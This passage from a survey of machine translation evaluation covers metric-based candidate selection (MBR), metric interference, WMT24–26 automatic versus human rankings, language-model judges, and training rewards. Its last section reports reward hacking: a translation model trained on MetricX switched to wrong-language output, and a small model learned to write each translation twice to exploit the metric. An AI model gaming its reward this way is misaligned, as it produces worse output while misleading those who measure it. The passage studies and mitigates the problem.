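Choosing translations by BLEU raised BLEU by 0.7 points and changed none of the nine learned metrics by more than 0.1. Choosing by chrF raised chrF by 1.4 points and improved all nine learned metrics, but only slightly, with a gain of less than 3% on MetricX. It also made BLEU and TER worse, which would fit the bias towards long output that Müller and Sennrich found.

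Kovacs and colleagues write that translations selected by lexical metrics do poorly on neural ones. The averages support this only for TER, whose selections scored worse than greedy search on all nine neural metrics. Selections by BLEU scored about the same as greedy search, and selections by chrF scored slightly better. All three look poor compared with COMET selection, which scored 87.4 on COMET and 1.40 on MetricX, and they may have meant that comparison.

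The averages combine very different results for individual languages. For English–German, BLEU selection lowered BLEU from 45.4 to 44.9 and chrF selection raised chrF from 70.1 to 70.4, but neither change was significant. For English–Chinese, BLEU selection raised BLEU from 11.6 to 15.1 but lowered chrF from 46.9 to 43.3, COMET from 87.0 to 86.5 and BLEURT from 73.3 to 71.9.

A BLEU score of 11.6 is oddly low for output with a chrF of 46.9. The most likely reason is that the listed settings include none for Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so BLEU can count a long run of characters as a single word. Matched selection then favoured output that happened to score well under that rule, which has nothing to do with translation. If the 14 pairs count equally, this pair accounts for about a third of the average BLEU gain.

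### What the raters found

Selecting by learned metrics had much larger effects. Selecting by MetricX cut the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66 and raised xCOMET-XXL from 82.3 to 85.5, while BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1. MetricX predicts an error score on the same scale as MQM. Judged by MetricX alone, selection had removed more than half of the errors, and the rise in xCOMET-XXL, another strong metric, seemed to confirm an improvement.

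Kovacs and colleagues checked this with MQM ratings of 400 segments from each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. Each segment had a single rater, who marked all its versions. This prevents a strict rater from penalising one version more than another, but it leaves no way to measure how consistent the ratings are.

The table gives average error points over the six pairs. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions. An ensemble is a group of metrics used together to select translations, and MetricX-QE is the version of MetricX that needs no reference.

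| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| Selected by MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Selected by MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Selected by an ensemble with lexical metrics | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Selected by an ensemble without them | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| Human reference | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

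Selecting with MetricX reduced style and terminology errors but added accuracy errors, and the total hardly changed. Selecting with MetricX-QE was significantly worse than greedy search. Raters judged 24 versions, each selected by a single learned metric, counting each language pair separately. They found fewer errors than in greedy output in six versions and more in 18. Six of the 18 increases were significant, but none of the decreases was.

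The raters never saw output selected by BLEU or chrF alone. The two metrics were used only as part of an ensemble, so this study has no direct human evidence on matched selection by either metric.

In one Chinese–English example, a fluent mistake scored better than a correct translation. A customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence says that the seller answered "not yet" and can ship it in the afternoon. Greedy search translated this correctly but a little clumsily. Selection by MetricX and by xCOMET-XXL returned a smoother sentence in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave that sentence 10 penalty points for accuracy, equal to two major errors. MetricX, on which lower is better, scored it 0.26, compared with 0.66 for the greedy translation, and xCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.

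COMET and CometKiwi (a quality-estimation version of COMET) both scored the wrong sentence below the greedy one, so either would have been a good held-out check for this sentence. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents more failures of MetricX and links them to reward hacking, where a model learns during training to exploit flaws in its reward.

The example also shows how noisy a single rating can be. A version saying the order "is not yet ready" got 5 points for accuracy, while one saying it "was not ready yet" got none.

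### Which metrics gave a warning

Kovacs and colleagues conclude that neural metrics overestimate the quality of selected translations even when a different neural metric selected them. To help show which metrics failed, the table below gives their Chinese–English results, with metric scores for the full test set and error points for the 400 rated segments. The ensemble in the last row contains every metric in the study that applies to this pair.

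| Selected by | Error points (MQM) | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy search) | 2.56 | 2.19 | 90.9 | 82.7 | 71.4 | 55.0 |
| MetricX | 3.15 | 1.01 | 93.9 | 82.1 | 70.8 | 49.5 |
| MetricX-QE | 3.05 | 1.25 | 93.4 | 81.9 | 70.7 | 49.0 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 3.04 | 1.41 | 96.2 | 81.8 | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 2.98 | 1.69 | 93.6 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 51.8 |
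| COMET | 2.65 | 1.73 | 92.5 | 84.6 | 72.6 | 54.8 |
| Ensemble | 2.43 | 1.57 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 73.4 | 56.4 |

MetricX and xCOMET-XXL scores improved in every row, as the shared-error model predicts, including the four where the raters found at least 16% more error points than in greedy output. Someone who selected translations with one metric and checked them with the other would have reported a clear gain. COMET and BLEURT were better checks. Their scores fell for translations selected by MetricX, MetricX-QE and xCOMET-XXL, and rose only slightly for those selected by CometKiwi.

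The English–German results are much the same. The raters found more errors in the translations selected with each of MetricX, MetricX-QE, xCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi than in greedy output. In all four cases, MetricX and xCOMET-XXL scores improved and COMET and BLEURT scores fell, though BLEURT never fell by more than 0.7 points.

So whether a second learned metric is a useful check depends on the metric. BLEURT isn't a safe choice either, because it sometimes disagreed with the raters. It rose by 1.2 points for COMET's Chinese–English selections, although the raters found slightly more errors in them. For English–Swahili, it fell by 2.2 points when MetricX-QE selected the translations, although the raters found slightly fewer errors (0.95 against 1.03). Picking the best check after seeing the human ratings is also a form of selection.

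chrF has a different weakness. In the Chinese–English table it fell sharply for the four worst selections and rose for the best. But for English–German it fell for every selection that the raters judged, including six that they scored better than greedy search. The best of them had 1.69 error points, compared with 2.22 for greedy search, yet its chrF was 65.1 against 70.1 and its BLEU 36.3 against 45.4. A researcher who insisted on stable lexical scores would have avoided all the bad selections and thrown away the best one too.

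### Why earlier studies found gains

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues found that selection by BLEURT improved translations, and two later human evaluations also favoured selection by a single learned metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their results differ mainly because the translations they started from were better. Gemini's greedy output had fewer errors than the human references in five of the six pairs, whereas raters in the earlier work rated the references above machine output. When there are few errors left to correct, the harm from a metric's biases can outweigh the benefit of selection.

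They add that earlier gains may have come from better fluency and style, which modern language models already provide. The ratings are consistent with this. Greedy output had only 0.29 points of fluency errors, and selecting with MetricX barely changed that figure.

Another suggested explanation, which can be at most partly right, is that MBR with a metric like MetricX compares candidates with one another but not with the source, so it can select a fluent mistake that many samples share. MetricX-QE does compare each candidate with the source, and its selections had even more accuracy errors. xCOMET-XXL also uses the source, and its selections had more accuracy errors than greedy output in both language pairs where raters evaluated them.

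They also checked whether text type made a difference, since social media posts and speech transcripts are unlike the data the metrics were trained on. They found no clear pattern, although each text type had only some of the 400 segments.

The high quality of the greedy output also matters for BLEU and chrF. If the reference contains more errors than the translation being evaluated, matching the reference's wording is weak evidence of quality.

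Kovacs and colleagues estimated whether another metric would have selected better translations. They scored the rated translations against the 128 samples, as MBR does, and correlated the scores with the MQM ratings. The average rank correlation over the six pairs was 0.10 for both BLEU and chrF, and 0.16 for both MetricX and BLEURT. When they used the human reference instead of the samples, the correlation for both BLEU and chrF fell to 0.08.

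This is the closest the study comes to evaluating BLEU and chrF as utilities, and it suggests that both are weak guides. But the test covers only translations that other methods chose, which may differ from the rest of the pool. Selecting with a weak metric also does little damage if it mostly returns the greedy translation, and BLEU selection changed the average scores very little.

### Selecting with several metrics

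The best results came from ensembles. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 by each metric and chose the one with the lowest average rank. Suppose three metrics each rank a different one of four candidates first, and all three rank the fourth candidate second. The fourth wins with an average rank of 1, while the other three average 1.67. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences between scores, so a metric that hugely overrates a translation can only rank it first.

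The metrics in an ensemble need to differ from one another. One ensemble used MetricX-QE to cut the pool to 32 candidates and MetricX to choose among them. Its translations had 1.53 error points, no better than greedy search. Two broader ensembles, which combined MetricX and MetricX-QE with COMET, BLEURT, YiSi and others, had 1.27 and 1.28. A third, which used MetricX-QE to filter the pool and then a mix of learned metrics and YiSi to choose, also had 1.27. All three were significantly better than greedy search.

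Raters judged the translations equally good with or without lexical metrics in the ensemble. BLEU, however, averaged 25.7 over the 14 pairs with lexical metrics and 24.0 without them, and a gap of 1.7 points would normally count as a clear win. Both versions had lower BLEU than greedy search but fewer errors.

Selecting translations with an ensemble of metrics leaves fewer metrics for evaluating them. If the ensemble uses every available metric, none is left for the evaluation, and an error that all the metrics share still goes undetected. Kovacs and colleagues needed human ratings to show that their ensembles worked.

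### How selection distorts scores segment by segment

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem metric interference, or MINT, which means using the same or related metrics both to develop a system and to evaluate it. The paper distinguishes direct interference, as in MBR, from indirect interference, where the metric shapes the model beforehand.

For the indirect kind, they trained a small language model on 80,000 translation examples selected from 10 million, either at random or using one of three QE metrics. Scores were usually highest on the metric used to select the data, or on a closely related one. The side effects were milder than with MBR. For English–Chinese, selecting data with CometKiwi raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2 and chrF from 24.4 to 26.6, and scores on the learned metrics improved too.

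For MBR they used Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation, in its version with 7 billion parameters. With pools of 20 candidates, these were the English–Chinese results:

| Selected by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy search) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
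| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

The BLEU scores of around 44 on the same test set where Gemini scored 11.6 support the suspicion about word splitting. Selecting by chrF barely raised chrF, and selecting by BLEU did not raise BLEU. The pool was probably too small, as Eikema and Aziz's pool of 30 samples had been, and greedy search is a strong baseline.

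Averages hide what happens to individual segments, so Pombal and colleagues compared two kinds of improvement segment by segment. The first was switching from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one, without selection. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. The second was using COMET to select translations from the smaller model. The two metrics still moved together for about 63% of segments, but for about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. If two ordinary systems differed by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

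COMET may just be rewarding good paraphrases in these cases, so the comparison with human scores matters more. It uses English–Chinese data from WMT's 2024 competition, where one entry used COMET selection, and compares that entry and GPT-4 with four systems that did not use COMET. For the same difference in human scores, the entry with COMET selection had a larger advantage on COMET than GPT-4 did.

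The distortion also affected related metrics. When translations were selected using BLEURT, COMET scores were too high for a given change in chrF, though by less than BLEURT scores were. In the table above, BLEURT selection lowered average COMET, so a held-out metric can still overrate the selected translations even when its average falls.

The lexical metrics agree even more closely. Across translations of the same sentence, the rank correlation between BLEU and chrF was 0.94, compared with 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT. Metrics can agree because they both track quality or because they make the same errors, so this correlation doesn't measure how much of one metric's inflation the other would miss. But because BLEU and chrF rank translations almost identically, a rise in chrF offers little independent evidence that selecting by BLEU improved quality.

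### BLEU and chrF gains in three studies

Pombal and colleagues repeated the English–Chinese experiment with 50 candidates and describe the conclusions as similar. But the numbers for the lexical metrics are rather different, because selecting by BLEU and chrF raised both scores this time.

*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* adds a 2026 replication with M2M100, a much weaker model with 418 million parameters. The table shows its English–German results beside the others. Each figure is the change from output without selection.

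| Model and language pair | Candidates | BLEU, selected by BLEU | COMET, selected by BLEU | chrF, selected by chrF | COMET, selected by chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 14 pairs | 128 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Tower, English–Chinese | 20 | −0.12 | −0.05 | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Tower, English–Chinese | 50 | +1.03 | +0.21 | +1.00 | +0.20 |
| M2M100, English–German | 256 | +0.90 | −0.19 | +2.05 | +0.60 |

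Choosing translations by the metric that scored them raised that metric whenever the pool was large enough. The number of pseudo-references also mattered. With 256 candidates, M2M100's BLEU fell by 1.7 points when each candidate was compared with only four pseudo-references, and rose by 0.3 points with 32.

COMET scores changed little, and in no consistent direction, when translations were selected by BLEU. They rose somewhat more when translations were selected by chrF, and for Gemini and M2M100 the other learned metrics rose too. This is mild evidence in favour of chrF, but the only professional ratings of chrF-selected output, from the 2021 news texts, showed no reliable improvement despite a similar gain.

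Judged by COMET, selecting translations by BLEU did not inflate the BLEU gains. The two Tower models allow a rough comparison. With greedy search, the larger model scored 0.57 higher than the smaller one on BLEU and 0.10 higher on COMET. Selecting by BLEU from 50 candidates raised BLEU by 1.03 and COMET by 0.21, so each BLEU point came with about the same COMET gain as it did without selection.

xCOMET rose by 0.46 with the larger model and fell by 0.09 with BLEU selection. MetricX improved from 1.40 to 1.36 with the larger model and did not change with BLEU selection. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they show that the conclusion can easily depend on which held-out metric is used.

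### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the inflated score itself. Their method, MINTADJUST, estimates what the selecting metric would have been if the translation had come from a system that never used it. With COMET as the selecting metric, it works like this:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that did not use COMET.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics, here chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
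3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the COMET-selected translations with the other metrics, and report the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of scores on other metrics average 84 on COMET. If a selected translation has the same combination but scores 88 on COMET, MINTADJUST replaces the 88 with 84. The method needs no human ratings. However, it removes only the part of the score that is specific to COMET, so an error that COMET shares with the other metrics stays in the adjusted score. It also removes any real improvement that only COMET can detect.

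They tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT's 2024 competition, comparing the system that used COMET selection with its competitors. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 minus the difference between two p-values for whether one system beats another, one from human scores and one from the metric's scores. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.10, the accuracy for that pair of systems is 0.92. The strong systems in the last column are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

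| Metric | All competitors | Strong competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used for selection) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

No held-out metric did better than COMET, even though COMET was used to select the output, and chrF did far worse than any learned metric. This counts against the standard advice to check with a different metric. chrF was a useful warning sign when Kovacs and colleagues compared versions of one system's output, at least for Chinese–English, but different systems also differ in style, and a lexical metric can't separate differences in style from differences in quality.

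MINTADJUST's advantage over uncorrected COMET is negligible overall and small among strong systems. About three fifths of the advantage among strong systems comes from one language pair, Japanese–Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.218 to 0.266. The correction changed nothing in six of the 11 pairs. In the comparison with all competitors, a drop in English–Ukrainian accuracy from 0.814 to 0.715 almost cancelled the improvements in several other pairs.

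Other inputs worked better. Accuracy reached 0.866 with only reference-based metrics and training data from all the other systems. But Pombal and colleagues tried 18 combinations of inputs and training systems, so the best figure is probably somewhat too high. Averaging the rescaled segment scores of the same metrics gave 0.846, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the choice of metrics rather than the regression.

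*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* addresses overfitting earlier, during selection. It uses singular value decomposition to split MBR's table of utilities into patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. The method keeps the top one to three patterns, discards the rest as noise, and picks the candidate with the highest average utility in the simplified table.

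With BLEURT as the utility, keeping one pattern lowered BLEURT by 1.0 but raised BLEU by 0.6 and COMET by 0.1. With BLEU as the utility, keeping two patterns lowered every metric in the study, with BLEU falling by 0.2 and COMET by 0.3.

This approach may have limited benefits. If a metric favours long translations or common words, a candidate with that property scores higher against nearly every pseudo-reference. The bias is then one of the strongest patterns in the table, so the method would keep it. Removing weak patterns should mainly reduce chance errors, which belong to the estimation gap.

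### How many ratings it would take

Human ratings avoid the problem of shared metric errors, but detecting small effects requires many ratings. In the English–German ratings that Kovacs and colleagues collected, a difference of 0.53 error points from greedy search was significant at the 5% level with 400 segments, but a difference of 0.39 was not. BLEU selection lowered the error score by only 0.175 on the 2021 news texts. If the ratings were equally noisy, an effect of that size would need roughly 2,000 to 3,700 segments just to have a 50% chance of reaching significance.

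The real number may be lower, because translations selected by BLEU stay close to the baseline, and differences between similar translations vary less. Raters could also judge only the sentences whose translation changed. The average over the whole test set would still be correct as long as each unchanged sentence is counted as a difference of zero.

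## 2024 to 2026: shared tasks, new judges and current practice

WMT's yearly translation competition tests how far automatic scores can be trusted, because metrics rank all the entries and human raters then rank the best of them. Some teams use a metric to select their translations. If this inflates their scores, those teams should rank lower with the raters than with the metrics.

### WMT24: one system first in every automatic ranking

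In 2024 the organisers built their automatic ranking, AutoRank, from MetricX and the QE metric CometKiwi. They rescaled each metric's scores to run from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems, then averaged the two. Unbabel-Tower70B, whose developers selected its output by MBR with COMET, got 1.0 in all 11 language pairs.

Human raters ranked Unbabel-Tower70B lower than AutoRank did. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, count it as a winner in eight language pairs. That count is generous, because winners include every system in the top group that significance tests couldn't separate, leaving human translations aside. In English–Japanese, five other machine systems in that group had higher human scores than it did. Unbabel-Tower70B had the highest human score of any machine system only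 in English–Czech, and tied for it in English–Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the organisers simply prompted for one translation, won nine pairs but never came first on AutoRank.

The organisers' explanation is that they probably ranked systems with the metric the team had used for MBR, which they give as COMET. The overlap was less direct, since AutoRank used CometKiwi, a relative of COMET. They had added MetricX because it has a different design and underlying model, but the system's score of 1.0 means it was first, or within rounding of first, on both metrics, so MetricX did not reveal the problem either.

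Some of the gap may come from the human evaluation. In English–Spanish, ESA raters ranked Unbabel-Tower70B fifth of 13 machine systems. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), where annotators marked errors with MQM, it came second of 14, with 0.20 error points against 0.12 for GPT-4. Also, a system that is first everywhere can only stay level or fall in another ranking, so losing a few places would be normal even without inflation.

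### WMT25: a panel with language-model judges

The following year, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used five scores for most language pairs. Three came from the learned metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The other two came from language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which are general-purpose models prompted to grade a translation. Each judge used the source but no reference, and gave a score out of 100 in the style of an ESA annotator. The prompt, called GEMBA-ESA, also named the target language, because quality-estimation metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

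To combine the five, the organisers rescaled each system's score *x* on each metric:

$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{\text{maximum}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

They averaged the five values of *z* and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. If they had divided by the distance from the worst system instead, one terrible entry would have left the good systems with nearly identical scores.

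They hoped the judges would reduce the bias towards systems that rerank candidates with MBR or QE, but still warned that the ranking "may exhibit a bias toward systems that employ re-ranking techniques". The learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and some teams had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a training reward.

The separate English–Czech scores show what the judges added. Higher is better in every column, and the last column comes from the official human evaluation.

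| System | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 | 0.628 | −6.5 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 0.630 | −6.6 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

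Laniqo, a system with 9 billion parameters that used MBR and QE, had the second-highest xCOMET score in the competition. Both judges gave it the lowest score of the 19 machine systems that people rated, and the raters put it 17th, so the judges worked well as a held-out check here. They also put Gemini ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, as the raters did, though one judge, Command A, did so by only a tenth of a point. The learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead by wider margins, which gave it the higher combined score.

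The judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, had biases too. Both scored GPT-4.1 above DeepSeek-V3, while the raters scored DeepSeek-V3 more than four points higher. Each judge was also grading its own translations.

### Automatic and human places compared

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. The official results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 pairs and Shy-hunyuan-MT well behind it overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and from GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Both rewards were closely related to metrics on the AutoRank panel. The developers did not report reranking. With only 7 billion parameters, the model was still the best of the smaller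 open systems.

For a broader comparison, the averages below use the official tables and cover up to 13 language pairs. They leave out Egyptian Arabic, discussed later, and the two pairs that the organisers ranked by chrF++ alone. A system's place is its rank among the machine systems that people rated, and tied systems share the average place.

| System | Reported use of metrics | Pairs | Place on AutoRank | Place with raters |
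|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training reward | 13 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Command A-WMT | MBR | 13 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Yolu | MBR | 10 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | 11 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Wenyiil | MBR and QE | 10 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Algharb | MBR and QE | 10 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| UvA-MT | None | 12 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 13 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 13 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 11 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
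| Claude 4 | None | 13 | 10.3 | 6.2 |

Four of the six systems that selected translations with metrics ranked at least two places lower with the raters than on AutoRank, and four of the five that didn't ranked higher. The exceptions were Wenyiil and Algharb, which used both MBR and QE but ranked higher with the raters, and UvA-MT, which reported neither but fell by more than two places. The organisers' table doesn't list which metrics each team used for selection, so it is only a guess that teams whose metrics were unlike the panel's escaped the inflation.

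Command A allows a closer comparison because Cohere entered a tuned version that used MBR, and the organisers separately ran the ordinary model. A lower AutoRank is better.

| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, tuned with MBR | Raters, ordinary | Raters, tuned with MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
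| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in every row. The translations improved in the first four rows and got slightly worse in German, though the Italian improvement wasn't significant. In Italian, the tuned version had a much better AutoRank than GPT-4.1 (2.6 against 4.5) but a lower human score (75.5 against 79.0), so the gain was probably real but AutoRank still overstated the quality of the translations. The tuning included preference training as well as MBR, and Command A was one of the judges, so the table can't show how much of the change in AutoRank or in translation quality came from selection.

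### Other reasons for the shifts

Egyptian Arabic is the most extreme case. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on AutoRank, but the raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. QE metrics don't usually receive a label for the target language, so they are likely to miss this error. CometKiwi gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and GPT-4.1 0.534. A system could write Modern Standard Arabic even if its team didn't select on any metric, but selecting on one that ignores dialect could make the problem worse.

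Some shifts came from the raters. In English–Serbian, the task asked for Cyrillic script, but UvA-MT wrote 96% of its words in Latin script. The raters marked whole passages as errors but lowered the scores inconsistently, to anywhere from 90 to 10. UvA-MT fell from fifth place on AutoRank to twelfth in the human ranking. A researcher who re-annotated 40 of the documents thought UvA-MT's official score might be too low. Rater agreement also varied between language pairs, with a correlation of 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.69 for English–Icelandic.

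The two rankings also measured different things. AutoRank scored every paragraph separately. The ESA raters saw the document context and judged only half of the test set, which the organisers chose because the systems' translations differed most there. For the speech texts, the metrics compared translations with an automatic transcript that contained errors, while the raters watched the video. A system that corrected a transcript error could therefore lose points on the metrics.

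None of this explains well why Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on AutoRank in 15 language pairs but had the highest human score in only one of them, English–Korean. The most likely main cause is still that its rewards inflated its metric scores, which is the explanation the organisers suggest.

### WMT26: every system goes to the raters

In 2025 AutoRank also decided which systems people would rate, so a system with an inflated score could displace a better one from human evaluation. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that metrics would no longer make this selection. Under the WMT (2026) rules, people would evaluate all primary submissions in 23 language pairs, except broken outliers and possibly the weakest large systems if too many teams entered. The organisers also said they would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking, so the comparison that was possible in the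 previous two years cannot be repeated.

The organisers made this affordable by changing how people rate. Raters see several translations of a text together, using the protocol in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). A strict rater is then strict with all of them, which makes comparisons less noisy. The organisers also planned to sample dynamically, giving weaker systems fewer ratings as results come in and leaving more for the closely matched systems near the top (WMT, 2026). A small drawback is that a system that is unlucky in its first ratings gets fewer chances to recover.

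The organisers published the results at the November conference as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. The report on the parallel task on evaluation metrics is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models, cites both reports.

Human references are also becoming less central. Many of the 2026 language pairs had none. For the rest, according to the WMT (2026) metrics-task instructions, the reference was either machine output that people had edited or a pseudo-reference that a program had selected and reviewed. An edited translation keeps much of the wording of the system that produced it, so BLEU and chrF will give similar systems higher scores whether or not they translate better.

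### Selection by pairwise votes

A language-model judge can also choose the output. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, built their entry this way, without training a model:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate the text eight times. After the first attempt, the model sees its previous translation and receives a request to improve on it.
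2. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares every pair of translations from the same model and names the better one, or calls a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges sometimes favour a translation for its position.
3. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the translation with the highest total wins its group.
4. Each group's winner then meets all the translations in the other group, and the better overall total decides the output.

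This takes 142 comparisons per text, against 240 for a full tournament among all 16.

To choose a judge, Wu and colleagues used the ESA scores from WMT25. They took 198 English–Chinese and 200 English–Russian paragraphs and drew eight translations of each from the competing systems. With ties counted as half right, Gemini 3.5 Flash ordered about 61% of the pairs of Chinese translations and 65% of the Russian pairs as the raters had. The best QE metric, a large version of CometKiwi, scored 53% and 54%. Gemini's first choice was the raters' favourite for 36% of the Russian paragraphs, where chance would give 12.5%. For Chinese it was 20%, hardly better than the 18% for the largest version of MetricX.

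The team concludes that the traditional metrics "completely fail" at this ranking, but the test disadvantaged them because many of the WMT25 systems had already used such metrics for selection or training, which makes the metrics less informative about those systems' output. Few teams had used pairwise votes for selection, so the judge had an advantage it might lose if everyone did.

The validation also used translations from different systems, whereas the entry chose among successive revisions by one model, which are probably harder to tell apart. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged its own translations against those of GPT-5.4, and nobody checked in the validation whether it favoured its own.

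The evidence for the first step is weaker. To show that repeated revision gives better candidates than independent sampling, Wu and colleagues selected translations from GPT-4o mini with CometKiwi and scored them with COMET and MetricX. Kovacs and colleagues had found that scores from related learned metrics can all rise while the translations get worse. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings of their final output, although the WMT26 rules called for them.

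### Metrics and judges as training rewards

Reinforcement learning on metrics returned on a large scale with language models. The usual method now is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours translations that score above the average for their sentence. Google's 2016 experiment did the same, and BLEU rose but human ratings didn't. With GRPO, though, the score usually comes from a learned metric or a judge.

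*Mending the Holes* describes an attempt to improve translation into languages with few human translations. Because of that shortage, the researchers trained on source texts alone, with MetricX in its reference-free mode as the reward. They started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that covers about a hundred languages. When MetricX was the only reward, training raised the share of output in the wrong language from 8% to 92%.

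MetricX, which scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, had rewarded several kinds of bad output. For an English sentence about gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase, and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety.

A much smaller model learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation twice, and after training it did this every time. MetricX reads the source, the translation and any reference as one string of text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

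The remedy, called WALAR, adds two checks to the reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}+20\,F & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*F* measures how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. A separate language model finds matching words, and *F* combines the share of source words that have a match with the share of translated words that do. Omissions lower the share for the source, and additions lower the share for the translation.

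The next table shows why both checks were necessary. The last two columns are averages for translation out of representative languages such as English, Arabic and Swahili. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces from a fixed multilingual tokenizer, so it does not depend on spaces between words. Any output in the wrong language receives the minimum xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
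|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| WALAR | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

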